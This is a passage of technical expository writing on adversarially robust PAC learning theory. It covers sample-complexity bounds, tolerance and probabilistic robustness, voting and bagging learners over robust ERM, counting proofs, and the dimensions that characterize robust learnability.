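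In the earlier example of black-or-white images with at most two flips, k is 307,721 and log₂ k is about 18, so the perturbations raise the guaranteed sample size by a factor of about 18, ignoring constants. With up to r flips among p bits, log₂ k is at most r log₂(p + 1), so the guaranteed sample size grows at most in proportion to r. Under error-region risk, by contrast, the number of examples needed to learn conjunctions grows exponentially with r.

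Images stored on a computer take finitely many values, so even a ball has a finite k, but the bound is much weaker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values. If each can move up or down by 8 of its 256 levels, k can be as large as 17^3072, and log₂ k is about 12,600. The counterexample can still be built in this finite setting. With 12,000 inputs, it makes any proper learner that has 4,000 examples fail, although d = 1.

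Linear classifiers need no limit on k. By the worst-margin formula derived earlier, the classifier h(x) = sign(w·x + b) has robust loss 1 on (x, y) exactly when

y(w·x) + yb − r‖w‖ ≤ 0

where ‖w‖ is the dual norm of w. The left side is a linear function of the p + 2 numbers (yx, y, −r), with coefficients (w, b, ‖w‖). Linear functions of p + 2 numbers, without a separate offset, have VC dimension p + 2, so d_U is at most p + 2 for every norm and every radius. The linear classifiers themselves have VC dimension p + 1. For a 28-by-28 image the comparison is 786 against 785, so the distribution-free guarantees for robust and standard learning are almost the same.

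A more general condition uses the margin region of a classifier h, which is the set of inputs x for which h gives both labels within U(x). In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner proved that a class with finite d is properly robustly learnable if the margin regions of its members also have finite VC dimension as a collection. When x belongs to U(x), the robust loss is 1 exactly when h is wrong at x or x lies in the margin region. The number of robust loss patterns on n examples is therefore at most the number of standard error patterns times the number of margin patterns. Both grow polynomially in n, so their product eventually falls below 2^n. Of the inputs in the counterexample, the margin region of h_B contains exactly those in B, so the margin regions produce every subset and the condition fails.

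They also found that unlabeled data can make proper learning possible. If some member of H has zero robust risk, it is enough for the learner to know the input distribution or to have enough unlabeled examples. This fits the proof above, where every label is + and the learner lacks only the list of inputs that occur.

### Tolerance: comparison at a slightly larger radius

The radius of a perturbation set is partly a guess. Someone who asks for robustness at r = 0.10 would usually be content with a classifier that does as well at 0.10 as the best one does at 0.11. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, turned this into a weaker goal. Let U(x) be the ball of radius r around x and V(x) the ball of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ > 0 is the tolerance. The learner must achieve

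R_U(ĥ; D) ≤ (lowest R_V in H) + ε

Their first learner adds random noise in training and averages the predictions at test time, as is common in practice. It replaces each training input x with a random point from V(x) and trains an ordinary classifier h on these points. It then gives each test input z the majority label of h in the ball of radius γr around z. For any z in U(x), this small ball lies inside V(x) and, in p-dimensional space, fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^p of it. If h errs on less than half that fraction of V(x), its errors can't form a majority in any of the small balls, so the smoothed classifier is right throughout U(x). This requires an extremely accurate h. The guarantee covers only the realizable setting, and the number of examples grows exponentially with p, through a factor (1 + 1/γ)^p that is already 2.6 × 10^10 for γ = 0.1 and p = 10.

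Without tolerance, the recipe can fail on thresholds on a line. Let r = 1, let the perturbation sets exclude their endpoints, and let two inputs be equally likely, −1 with label − and 1 with label +. The two sets meet at 0, so only a threshold at exactly 0 is robust. A learner that trains on random points from these sets has probability zero of choosing 0. Its threshold falls to one side, so one of the two inputs fails and the robust risk is 1/2. With tolerance, this risk does not count as a failure, because the learner is compared with the best threshold at the larger radius, where the sets overlap and the best robust risk is also 1/2.

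In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues found a learner that avoids the exponential cost and is still simple. It runs RERM at the larger radius and then smooths the result by taking majorities over balls of radius γr. In the realizable setting it needs about

[ d(log d + p log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ) ] / ε

examples, up to logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1 and p = 10, the term p log₂(1 + 1/γ) is only about 35. The proof imagines a finite set of checkpoints inside each V(x), chosen so that any error region filling more than a small share of V(x) contains at least one of them. Since the checkpoints are finite in number, the d log k bound controls the errors that they detect. Any error region that they miss is so small that smoothing removes it. The learner itself never has to construct the checkpoints.

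Tolerance does not restore proper learning. Ashtiani and colleagues proved this by changing the counterexample so that errors occur arbitrarily close to an input. On the line with r = 1, they assign a different prime number q to each subset B. For each input x_j in B, the classifier h_B outputs − at x_j + 1/q, x_j + 1/q², x_j + 1/q³ and so on. Different primes never produce the same point, so d is still 1. But each sequence converges to x_j, so h_B errs in every ball around x_j and its robust risk is the same at both radii. The counting argument for proper learners therefore still applies. Smoothing would turn each of these classifiers into one that outputs + everywhere, since the isolated points have no volume, but that classifier is not in the class. Ashtiani and colleagues call their learner "almost proper" because its output is a smoothed member of H.

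For some classes, tolerance makes the smoothing step unnecessary. Raman, Subedi and Tewari proved in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2023) that RERM alone is enough if every point of U(x) lies in a small ball, inside the larger perturbation set, on which h gives a single label. This condition rules out isolated errors. Linear classifiers under norm balls satisfy it because any point on one side of a hyperplane belongs to a ball that stays on that side.

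Tolerance originally also reduced the number of examples needed. Montasser's voting learner has since removed that advantage, because it needs about (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples without any tolerance, though it has to run RERM many times instead of once.

### Probabilistic robustness: ignoring rare perturbations

Robey and colleagues proposed a probabilistic loss that does not count rare failures. Given a distribution over perturbations, such as the uniform distribution on a ball, and a fraction ρ, the loss on (x, y) is 1 if h mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations of x, and 0 otherwise. They showed that proper learning becomes possible for some classes on which it is impossible under robust loss. But Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning*, proved that for every ρ below 1 there is still a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn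 under this loss.

A single bad point no longer affects the loss, so the construction replaces the private points with private regions and adds a region that all the classifiers share. With ρ = 5% and two inputs, all four classifiers output − on a shared region that fills 5% of each perturbation set, and each private region fills another 1%. A classifier with a private region near x mislabels 6% of the perturbations of x and has loss 1, while a classifier without one mislabels 5% and has loss 0. The losses again take all four patterns. The VC dimension is still 1, since all classifiers agree on the shared regions and at most one outputs − at any other point. The construction works even for ρ = 99%, because it relies only on the jump in the loss at ρ.

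Raman and colleagues also found several changes that restore proper learning for every class of finite d. The sample sizes here leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the term for δ:

| Loss used to judge the learner | Loss used to judge the best member of H | Is proper learning always possible? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic, fraction ρ | The same | No | |
| Probabilistic, fraction ρ | Probabilistic, smaller fraction ρ* | Yes | d/((ρ − ρ*)²ε²) |
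| Probabilistic, fraction ρ | Robust loss | Yes | d/(ρ²ε²) |
| Gradual, with slope at most L | The same | Yes | dL²/ε² |

A gradual loss is one that changes without jumps as the fraction of mislabeled perturbations grows, such as that fraction divided by ρ and capped at 1. The fraction is an average of standard losses, one for each perturbation, and standard losses converge uniformly when d is finite. Averaging them and applying a function of limited slope preserves the convergence. As ρ shrinks, the capped loss gets stricter but also steeper, so reducing ρ from 5% to 1% multiplies the required sample size by 25.

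For the comparison with a smaller fraction ρ*, Raman and colleagues define a ramp loss that is 0 up to ρ* and rises linearly to 1 at ρ. The ramp is at least the probabilistic loss at ρ and at most the one at ρ*. Its training errors converge uniformly, so a classifier with a low training error at ρ* also has a low risk at ρ. The guarantee weakens as the two levels get closer, through the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)², which is 400 for ρ = 10% and ρ* = 5%.

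Ordinary RERM is enough when the comparison is with robust loss. Raman and colleagues proved that its classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations for at most a certain share of inputs, equal to the lowest robust risk in H plus ε. This holds for any way of drawing perturbations that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the input. So even where RERM fails under robust loss, its errors are rare within most perturbation sets if it has enough data. Random testing will seldom find these errors, but an adversary who knows the classifier can search for them.

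## Proofs that voting removes the extra sample cost

For the class on which every proper learner fails, a vote of three classifiers is enough, because no two from the same group err at the same point. In other classes, many classifiers can err at the same point, but Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that voting still works for every class of finite VC dimension d and every perturbation set U. Their learner may need a number of examples exponential in d. Two papers from 2026 reduce this number to the same order as in standard learning.

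### The 2019 learner

The learner of Montasser and colleagues searches for a vote that correctly classifies every perturbation of every training example but depends on only a few of those examples. Suppose some member of H has zero robust risk. The learner first collects candidate voters by running RERM on every subset of the n training examples of a fixed size proportional to d, which gives on the order of n^d candidates.

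Next, the learner inflates the sample by adding every perturbation z of each x_i with the label y_i. The inflated sample is usually infinite, but a finite list of candidate classifiers can produce only finitely many patterns of right and wrong answers, so the learner keeps one perturbed point for each pattern and discards the rest. The dual VC dimension d* limits the number of patterns to roughly n^(d·d*).

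The learner then applies boosting, which builds an accurate vote out of mediocre classifiers by repeatedly giving more weight to the points that the classifiers chosen so far get wrong. For any weights, boosting needs a candidate that errs on less than a third of the total weight. To see that one exists, suppose about d perturbed points are drawn at random according to the weights. By standard theory, there is a positive chance that every classifier in H that is right on all the drawn points errs on less than a third of the weight. For such a draw, running RERM on the training examples that the points came from returns a classifier that is right on all perturbations of those examples, including the drawn points. This classifier therefore errs on less than a third of the weight, and it is already on the list of candidates.

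After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters are right at every point. Keeping only about d* suitably chosen voters changes this share by less than 1/18 at every point, so a majority is still right. Each remaining voter was trained on about d examples, so about d·d* examples determine the whole vote.

That makes the vote a compressed description of the sample, and compression limits overfitting. If s of the n examples are enough to reconstruct a classifier, there are at most n^s such classifiers, and each can be tested on the examples not used to reconstruct it. A classifier that is robustly right on all n examples then has robust risk at most about (s log n + log(1/δ))/n. With s = d·d*, and ignoring logarithmic factors and the δ term, the learner needs about d·d*/ε examples. In the agnostic setting, the bound is about d·d*/ε².

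For linear classifiers, d* is of the same order as d, so the bound is roughly d²/ε. For the worst classes, d* is 2^(d+1) − 1. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) conjectured that this exponential factor is unnecessary. They had defined a complexity measure that determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many examples a given class and perturbation set require, and they believed that it never exceeds a constant times d.

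### Voting over random subsamples

In August 2026, Montasser proved the conjecture with a much simpler learner that combines RERM with bagging. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the data and combines the resulting predictors by vote. To train each predictor, Montasser's learner picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them.

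Hanneke and Shaeiri independently found a similar learner and published it in September. They form each subsample by keeping each example with probability 1/2, so a typical voter is trained on about half of the data. They call the method binomial bagging, after the distribution of the subsample's size. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas emerged from working iteratively with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Montasser reports using ChatGPT Pro and Codex while developing several of the ideas and proofs.

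In the realizable setting, both learners need on the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, for every distribution and every perturbation set. In the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Shaeiri need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², while Montasser has extra logarithmic factors. These rates match the lower bounds for standard learning, so no learner can improve on them for all U by more than a constant factor.

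The table compares the leading terms of the old and new realizable bounds at ε = 0.01, without constants, logarithms or the term for δ:

| d | d* | 2019 bound, d·d*/ε | 2026 bound, d/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63 | 31,500 | 500 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,047 | 2,047,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 4.2 billion | 2,000 |

Voting also removes the factor log k that appears in the bound for a single run of RERM when each U(x) has at most k members. For the CIFAR-10 images, that factor was about 12,600.

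The new result shows that robust and standard learning need the same amount of data when each is measured on its own worst-case distribution. On a particular distribution, robust learning can still need much more data than standard learning.

### Why a vote succeeds when its members fail

A vote errs at z only if at least half of its voters err at the same z. Montasser expresses the difference this makes as a change in the order of two operations. Let ĥ_S be the classifier that RERM returns from a random sample S. The expected robust risk of a single RERM is

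average over S and (x, y) of [ 1 if some z in U(x) has ĥ_S(z) ≠ y, otherwise 0 ]

For some classes this stays above a positive constant at every sample size, for a suitable distribution. The vote depends on a different quantity:

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over z in U(x) of Pr_S( ĥ_S(z) ≠ y ) ]

In the first expression, the adversary chooses z after seeing the trained classifier. In the second, it must choose one z for each input before the sample is drawn, so it gains only to the extent that many different RERMs err on that z. The second expression shrinks roughly like d/n.

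A single RERM can have a robust risk of 1/2 on the class that defeats proper learners. In the group built for samples of 100 examples, 200 of the 300 inputs occur, and each h_B fails on the 100 inputs in B. A single RERM can therefore fail on 100 of the 200 inputs that occur.

Voting runs RERM on many independent samples of 100 examples and takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. Only one classifier h_B errs at any given perturbed point, so the vote errs there only if at least half of the samples produce that h_B. RERM can return h_B only from a sample that contains no member of B. If j members of B occur under D, a sample misses them all with probability (1 − j/200)^100, which is 61% for j = 1 and 37% for j = 2. A classifier that fails on two or more inputs that occur under D therefore can't come from half of the samples. At most two classifiers can each come from half of the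 samples, and each fails on at most one input that occurs, so the vote's robust risk is at most 2/200, or 1%.

For a general class, Montasser proves the bound by choosing in advance one perturbation φ(x) for each input x. If the adversary always plays φ(x), robust learning is standard learning with φ(x) in place of x. The VC dimension is still at most d, and RERM makes no training errors, because it is right on every perturbation of every training input. Standard theorems then show that, averaged over inputs, only about a d/n share of all RERMs err at φ(x), up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for every φ, including the one that sends each x to the perturbation on which the largest share of RERMs err. The argument does not bound the robust error of a single RERM, because its worst perturbations depend on the sample and so can't be fixed in advance.

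A real learner has only one sample, so it uses resamples of it in place of fresh samples. When Montasser tests the vote on an example held out of training, the relevant voters are those whose resamples omit that example. A resample omits any given example with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. The share of errors among these voters is therefore at most e times the share among all voters, a constant factor.

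### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri reach the same conclusion with an elementary count. They start from any n examples that some member of H classifies robustly. They remove one example, train the vote on the other n − 1, and check whether the vote is right on every perturbation of the removed example. They repeat this for each example and let q be the number of failures. If the examples are independent draws from D, the expected value of q/n equals the expected robust risk of a vote trained on n − 1 examples. They prove that q is at most 60d for every such sample and every U.

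For each failure i, we choose a witness z_i, which is a point in U(x_i) that the vote trained without example i misclassifies. We keep these witnesses fixed for the rest of the proof.

In the idealized vote, every subset of the available examples contributes one RERM. The full sample has 2^n subsets, and half of them omit example i. The test on example i uses the votes of the RERMs from that half. Since the vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of these RERMs err there, which means that at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets produce a RERM that errs at z_i. This holds for each of the q witnesses, so on average a subset's RERM errs on at least q/4 of them.

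The errors can't all come from a few subsets, because no subset errs on more than q witnesses. Let g be the share of subsets that err on at least q/5 witnesses. The average number of errors is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. Since this average is at least q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

Sauer's lemma limits how varied these errors can be. It states that a class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways when q is at least d. The correct labels of the witnesses are fixed, so the same limit applies to patterns of errors. At least 2^n/16 subsets err on q/5 or more witnesses, and they share at most (eq/d)^d patterns, so some single pattern must come from at least

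2^n / (16(eq/d)^d)

subsets.

That pattern contains at least q/5 errors. If a subset includes example i, its RERM is right throughout U(x_i), and so at z_i. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so large values of q are impossible. For d = 10 and q = 600, the left side is about 10^36 and the right side about 2 × 10^23. The inequality fails whenever q is at least 60d, which proves the theorem.

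For each failure, this argument uses only one witness from the perturbation set. The private errors that prevent uniform convergence for RERM do not matter here, because all voters are evaluated on the same q points, and H can label those points in no more ways than in standard learning.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also describe the proof in terms of information. An error at z_i reveals that the voter's subset omitted example i. If q is large, a typical voter's errors therefore reveal an amount of information about its subset proportional to q. But the pattern of errors has only (eq/d)^d possibilities, so it can carry at most about d log(eq/d) bits.

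The constants are larger than necessary. With d = 10, the bound q ≤ 60d guarantees an expected robust risk of 1% only with about 60,000 or more examples. Solving the inequality directly gives q < 350, which lowers the number to about 35,000. Both numbers are far above the 1,000 in the table, which leaves out constants, but far below 2 million.

### Confidence, and data with no perfectly robust classifier

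A bound on the expected risk is weaker than a PAC guarantee. By itself, it implies that with probability at least 1 − δ the risk is at most 1/δ times its expected value, which is 20 times for δ = 5%. To replace this factor with an added log(1/δ), both papers use a technique from standard learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri train one vote on the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, and then take a majority over these votes. The vote trained on the first t examples is tested on example t + 1, which it has not seen, so the losses on these tests track the true risks closely. The final majority errs at z only if at least half of the votes err at z, so its robust risk is at most twice their average robust risk.

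In the agnostic setting, the counting proof no longer applies because RERM may fail on an example in its own subsample. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare errors on kept and omitted examples. On the kept examples, RERM does at least as well as any other member of H. A standard bound for classes of VC dimension d shows that, at the fixed witnesses, errors on omitted examples exceed errors on kept ones by at most about √(dn) on average.

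Their agnostic learner also has to choose how large a majority to require. It uses the first two thirds of the sample to give each point a score, the average share of RERMs that answer +, and the last third to pick the threshold at or above which the final classifier answers +. Picking the threshold is a one-dimensional problem even when U(x) is infinite, because each example needs only one number. The classifier is correct on all of U(x) for an example labeled − exactly when the highest score in U(x) is below the threshold, and for an example labeled + exactly when the lowest score is at or above it.

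Let R* be the lowest robust risk in H and v = (d + log(1/δ))/n. The learner's robust risk is at most

R* + C( √(R*·v) + v )

for a universal constant C. This bound covers both settings. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 130,000 examples, v is about 0.0001. Ignoring C, the excess over R* is then 0.01 percentage points if R* = 0, about 0.11 points if R* = 1%, and about 0.51 points if R* = 25%.

Montasser handles the agnostic setting with a reduction from the 2019 paper. One call to RERM finds the largest part of the sample that some member of H classifies robustly. Boosting then combines several bagged votes on that part into a majority of majorities. This approach introduces an extra factor of log² n inside the square root of the error bound.

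### The remaining price: calls to RERM

The idealized vote trains a RERM on every subset, which takes about 10^30 runs for just 100 examples. A random selection of subsets is enough if it preserves the vote wherever the majority is clear. Its vote shares must be approximately right at every point simultaneously, including points that only an adversary would find. Swapping the roles of points and classifiers turns this into a uniform convergence problem for a class of VC dimension d*, so about d* + log(1/δ) voters are enough in Montasser's learner.

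The proofs allow for sampling error by defining a failure as a quarter of the voters erring at the witness, rather than half. The counting argument still works with a larger constant. On all but a small fraction of inputs, more than three quarters of the voters in the ideal vote are then right at every perturbation, so a small change in the share of correct voters cannot overturn the result.

So d* now affects the number of RERM calls instead of the number of examples. Bagging still needs far fewer calls than the 2019 learner. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, ignoring constants, the 2019 learner's n^d is 10^30 calls, while d* is at most 2,047. Bagging can also run all its calls in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on earlier rounds.

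Standard learning needs far fewer calls. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) that three are enough in the realizable setting. Their learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, fits a classifier to each block with no training errors, and takes a majority vote. It needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, which is optimal.

Montasser showed that robust learning can require at least d* calls to RERM. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls has robust risk above 1/5, with probability at least 1/3, on some realizable distribution. This holds even if the learner is improper and can evaluate the classifiers that RERM returns at any points.

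The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows the idea. Suppose that the learner makes two calls and RERM returns h₁ and h₂. The construction contains a pair of points a and b on which the classifiers answer as follows:

| Point | h₁ | h₂ | All other classifiers | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | − | + | + | + |
| b | − | + | − | − |

h₁ and h₂ each give the same answer at a and b, so the learner cannot tell the points apart. It can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. A third classifier would separate the points, and the majority vote of the three would be right at both.

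For larger d, the construction contains a pair of points that cannot be told apart by any given set of up to d* − 1 returned classifiers, with the pair depending on the set. It repeats this pattern on so many separate, independently shuffled blocks of points that a test input almost always comes from a block absent from the training data. The class is also so large that RERM is very unlikely to return the one classifier with zero robust risk. The learner's expected robust risk is therefore above 0.49, which implies the stated probability.

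The lower bound assumes that the learner knows the class only through RERM calls. If the learner knew how every member of H labels every point, it could find the hidden pairs itself. The classes used to prove the bound are also artificial. For linear classifiers, d* is about equal to d, and Montasser notes that for feed-forward networks with threshold activations it is polynomial in d. For many such classes, the obstacle is that even a single RERM call is hard to carry out.

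For neural networks, adversarial training would have to replace those calls. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks reduces their robust generalization gap. The theorem does not answer this question because it assumes that each voter correctly classifies every perturbation of its own training examples.

### When a proper learner can match the vote

A vote of many classifiers is slower to run and harder to inspect than a single classifier, so it is useful to know when one member of H can replace it. In standard learning, using a proper learner, which must return a member of H, adds little to the number of examples needed. Any rule that returns a member of H with no training errors needs at most about log(1/ε) times the optimal number, a factor of 4.6 at ε = 0.01. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal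 SVM Bound*, asked which classes let a proper learner avoid even this factor.

Their answer uses the projection number K, which measures how well a single member of H can imitate a majority vote. K is the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with the collection's majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/K of the classifiers disagree with it. For thresholds on a line, K = 2, because the majority vote of an odd number of thresholds is the middle threshold.

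Bousquet and colleagues gave a proper learner for standard loss that needs about K²(d log K + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri improve this to

(K d log K + log(1/δ))/ε

and prove that the new bound also holds for robust loss in the realizable setting, again for every U. Their learner trains RERMs on the subsets as before and then outputs a member of H that agrees with the majority wherever the dissent is small. If this classifier errs at a witness z_i, at least a fraction 1/K of the voters trained without example i must err there too. The counting proof then goes through with 1/K in place of 1/2 and allows on the order of K d log K failures. A final majority over different values of t would leave H, so the learner instead tests several of the resulting classifiers on held-out examples and keeps the best.

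The class on which proper learners fail has an infinite projection number. If we take a large collection of different classifiers from one of its groups, at most one of them differs from the majority label + at each point in that group's perturbation sets. But no classifier in H labels all of these points +, so none can match the majority vote.

K drops to 2 if the class consists of all 2^m classifiers h_B on m inputs, including the one that answers + everywhere. When more than half of the voters are the same h_B, that classifier matches the majority. Otherwise, the classifier that answers + everywhere matches the majority wherever there is no tie. This class has d = 1, so a proper learner needs only about log(1/δ)/ε examples regardless of m, even though RERM can fail on it.

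## How learnability depends on the perturbation set

Voting learns every class of finite VC dimension d from about d/ε examples, whatever the perturbation set U. This guarantee must hold even for the worst U for each class. For a particular U, robust learning can need far fewer examples, and it can succeed even when d is infinite.

### Learnable classes with infinite VC dimension

Let H contain every function on an infinite set of inputs. Its VC dimension is infinite, so standard learning is impossible. Now suppose that U(x) is the whole input space for every x. Any classifier that uses both labels has robust risk 1, so only the two constant classifiers can do better. Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a single example is enough to choose between them in the realizable setting.

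In 2022 Montasser and colleagues added a more natural case. Inputs have infinitely many numerical features, H contains every linear classifier sign(w·x), and the adversary can set all but the first k features to any value. If w gives nonzero weight to a feature the adversary controls, the adversary can give w·x either sign by changing that feature alone, so the robust loss is 1 on every input. The learner can therefore ignore all but the first k features. Linear classifiers without an offset have VC dimension k on those features, so about k/ε examples are enough.

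In both cases a stronger adversary makes learning easier because the learner only has to match the best robust risk in H, and few classifiers do well against a strong adversary. That best risk may be high; for example, it is 1/2 if U(x) is the whole space and the two labels are equally common.

### Shattering whole perturbation sets

A condition that is both necessary and sufficient for robust learning must therefore depend on H and U together. One candidate is the full-set dimension, the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way while giving all points in each input's perturbation set the same label. For linear classifiers and ℓ2 balls, it equals the fat-shattering dimension, a standard measure of how many points a class can label in every way with a given margin. Learning always requires many training examples when the full-set dimension is large, because the labels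 of some of these inputs give no information about the labels of the others.

Montasser and colleagues constructed a class H that no learner can learn, even though its full-set dimension is 0. The construction uses a line with r = 1 and places inputs a_j at 10j − 1 and b_j at 10j + 1 for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The closed balls around a_j and b_j touch at a single point, c_j = 10j. Every classifier in H outputs + on the rest of the ball around a_j and − on the rest of the ball around b_j. For every pattern of labels on the points c_j, H contains a classifier that produces it. No ball is labelled entirely + by one classifier in H and entirely − by another, so the full-set dimension is 0.

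Suppose we take 1,000 of these pairs and flip a coin for each to decide whether a_j or b_j occurs in the data. If a_j occurs, a robust classifier must output + at c_j, and if b_j occurs, it must output −. A learner with 100 examples has seen at most 100 pairs and can only guess for the other 900, so its robust risk is at least 45% on average. Since the class has infinitely many pairs, the same argument applies to any sample size.

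The robust shattering dimension, s, is designed to detect this situation. H robustly shatters the points c₁, …, c_m if there are inputs a_j and b_j, possibly equal, whose perturbation sets both contain c_j, and if for every choice of m signs, some member of H outputs + throughout U(a_j) wherever the jth sign is + and − throughout U(b_j) wherever it is −. The dimension s is the largest number of points that H can robustly shatter. It is at least the full-set dimension and at most d, and it equals d when U(x) = {x}. For the touching balls, s is infinite.

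Montasser and colleagues proved that every learner needs at least on the order of (s + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (s + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. In their proof, one pair has probability 1 − 8ε and the others share the rest equally. With s = 101 and ε = 0.01, each of the other 100 pairs has probability 0.08%. A sample of 300 examples contains about 24 draws from those pairs on average, so at least 76 of them remain unseen on average. Guessing on 76 pairs gives a robust risk of about 3%, three times the target of 1%.

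### Learners that know U only at the training inputs

Learnability also depends on what the learner knows about U. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it knows H completely but sees U(x) only for its training inputs x. Adversarial training and votes over RERMs are local because computing a robust training error requires only the perturbation sets of the training inputs. Randomized smoothing is not local because it averages a classifier's predictions over perturbations of the test input.

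To show what a local learner can lose, they again use points a_j, b_j and c_j. Every classifier in H outputs + at a_j and − at b_j, and H contains every pattern of labels on the points c_j. This time c_j belongs to the perturbation set of only one of the two inputs, and a separate coin flip for each triple decides which:

| Coin | U(a_j) | U(b_j) | Label needed at c_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | a_j and c_j | b_j | + |
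| Tails | a_j | b_j and c_j | − |

Let D be uniform over the inputs a_j and b_j from 3n triples. A sample of n examples reveals the coin for at most n triples. A local learner can only guess the label of c_j for each of the others, of which there are at least 2n. On average, half of its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess makes the classifier fail on one of the triple's two inputs. The average robust risk is therefore at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. With n = 100, for example, the learner makes at least 200 guesses, so the classifier fails on average on at least 100 of the 600 inputs.

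A learner that knows U everywhere needs no examples. Given c_j, it checks whether a_j or b_j could have produced that point and outputs the corresponding label. (In the realizable setting c_j never occurs as an original input, because U(c_j) contains both a_j and b_j, which always get opposite labels.)

This result is consistent with the success of voting, because H labels the points c_j in every possible way and so has infinite VC dimension. If the class had only 300 triples, d would be 300, and a vote over RERMs would succeed with on the order of 300/ε examples. A learner that knows U would still need no examples. The voting bound holds for every U, but for this U it is much larger than the number of examples needed.

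### The global one-inclusion graph

In 2022 Montasser and colleagues described a learner that uses U at every input and is optimal up to constant factors for every H and U in the realizable setting. It generalizes the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 for standard learning. The vertices of the original graph are the labelings that H can give to n fixed points, and an edge joins two labelings that differ at one point. The n points include the test point, so two perturbations of the same input can lead to different graphs and contradictory predictions.

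The global one-inclusion graph has a vertex for every collection of n labeled examples that some member of H classifies robustly. Two of these datasets are neighbors if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples, (x, +) in one and (x′, −) in the other, have overlapping perturbation sets. Each point z in the overlap gives a separate edge between them, named z. An orientation points each edge toward one of its two datasets.

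Any orientation defines a learner. Given n − 1 training examples and a test input z, the learner finds every labeled example (x, y) such that z belongs to U(x) and some member of H is robust on the training set plus (x, y). If all of these examples have the same label, the learner outputs that label. If both labels occur, an edge named z joins every dataset completed with a + example to every dataset completed with a − example. The learner then looks for a completed dataset whose edges named z all point toward it, and outputs the label of that dataset's added example. At most one label can have such a dataset, and if neither does, the learner outputs +.

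The orientation also limits the learner's errors. If the learner trains on all of a dataset except one example (x, y), and no edge involving (x, y) points away from the full dataset, then it labels every point in U(x) correctly. The learner can therefore fail only on examples with an outgoing edge. With n − 1 training examples, its expected robust risk is at most the largest number of such examples in any dataset of n examples, divided by n.

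The optimal learner uses an orientation that makes this largest number as small as possible. Montasser and colleagues proved that with 2n − 1 examples, this learner's worst-case expected risk is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples. The proof uses the other learner to build an orientation. If an edge named z joins two datasets, the other learner can give only one label at z, so it can be reliable on at most one of them. If it is reliable on one, the edge can point toward that dataset.

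For the triples above, the graph has no edges, because U(a_j) and U(b_j) never overlap. For the touching balls, consider the 2^n datasets that contain one input from each of n pairs. Each dataset has n neighbors, one for each pair. Every edge points away from one of its two datasets, so for any n and any orientation, an average of n/2 examples per dataset have an outgoing edge.

Montasser and colleagues turn this contrast into a dimension, written G here. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has the following property: under every orientation, some dataset has at least n/3 examples with outgoing edges. They proved that H is robustly learnable with respect to U exactly when G is finite. In the realizable setting, the sample complexity is at least on the order of G/ε and at most on the order of

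(G log²(G/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

In the agnostic setting the upper bound has ε² in place of ε. The four examples so far all have infinite VC dimension, but their values of G are very different:

| Class and perturbation sets | Full-set dimension | s | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions, U(x) is the whole space | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear classifiers, k protected features | k | k | order k |
| Touching balls | 0 | infinite | infinite |
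| Triples, c_j in only one of U(a_j) and U(b_j) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2026, Montasser used bagging to prove the conjecture that G is at most a constant times d. The bound holds because learning needs at least on the order of G/ε examples, and bagging needs at most on the order of d/ε.

G is awkward to calculate because its definition refers to every orientation. Montasser and colleagues proposed a simpler quantity, the largest n for which some finite part of the graph gives every example in every dataset at least one edge. This quantity equals the VC dimension when U(x) = {x}. They conjecture that it also determines the sample complexity, but this remains unproved. They also conjecture that the robust shattering dimension does not determine it, because s could stay bounded while G grows. They reason by analogy with classification with many possible labels, where the Natarajan dimension, a similar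 dimension based on cubes, does not determine what is learnable, but a dimension based on looser structures does.

### When the learner knows U only in part

A designer may expect small changes to an image without knowing their exact size or shape. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that the true U belongs to a known family of candidates. The easiest families are ordered, meaning that of any two candidates, one is at least as demanding as the other for every member of H and every input. Balls of unknown radius are an example.

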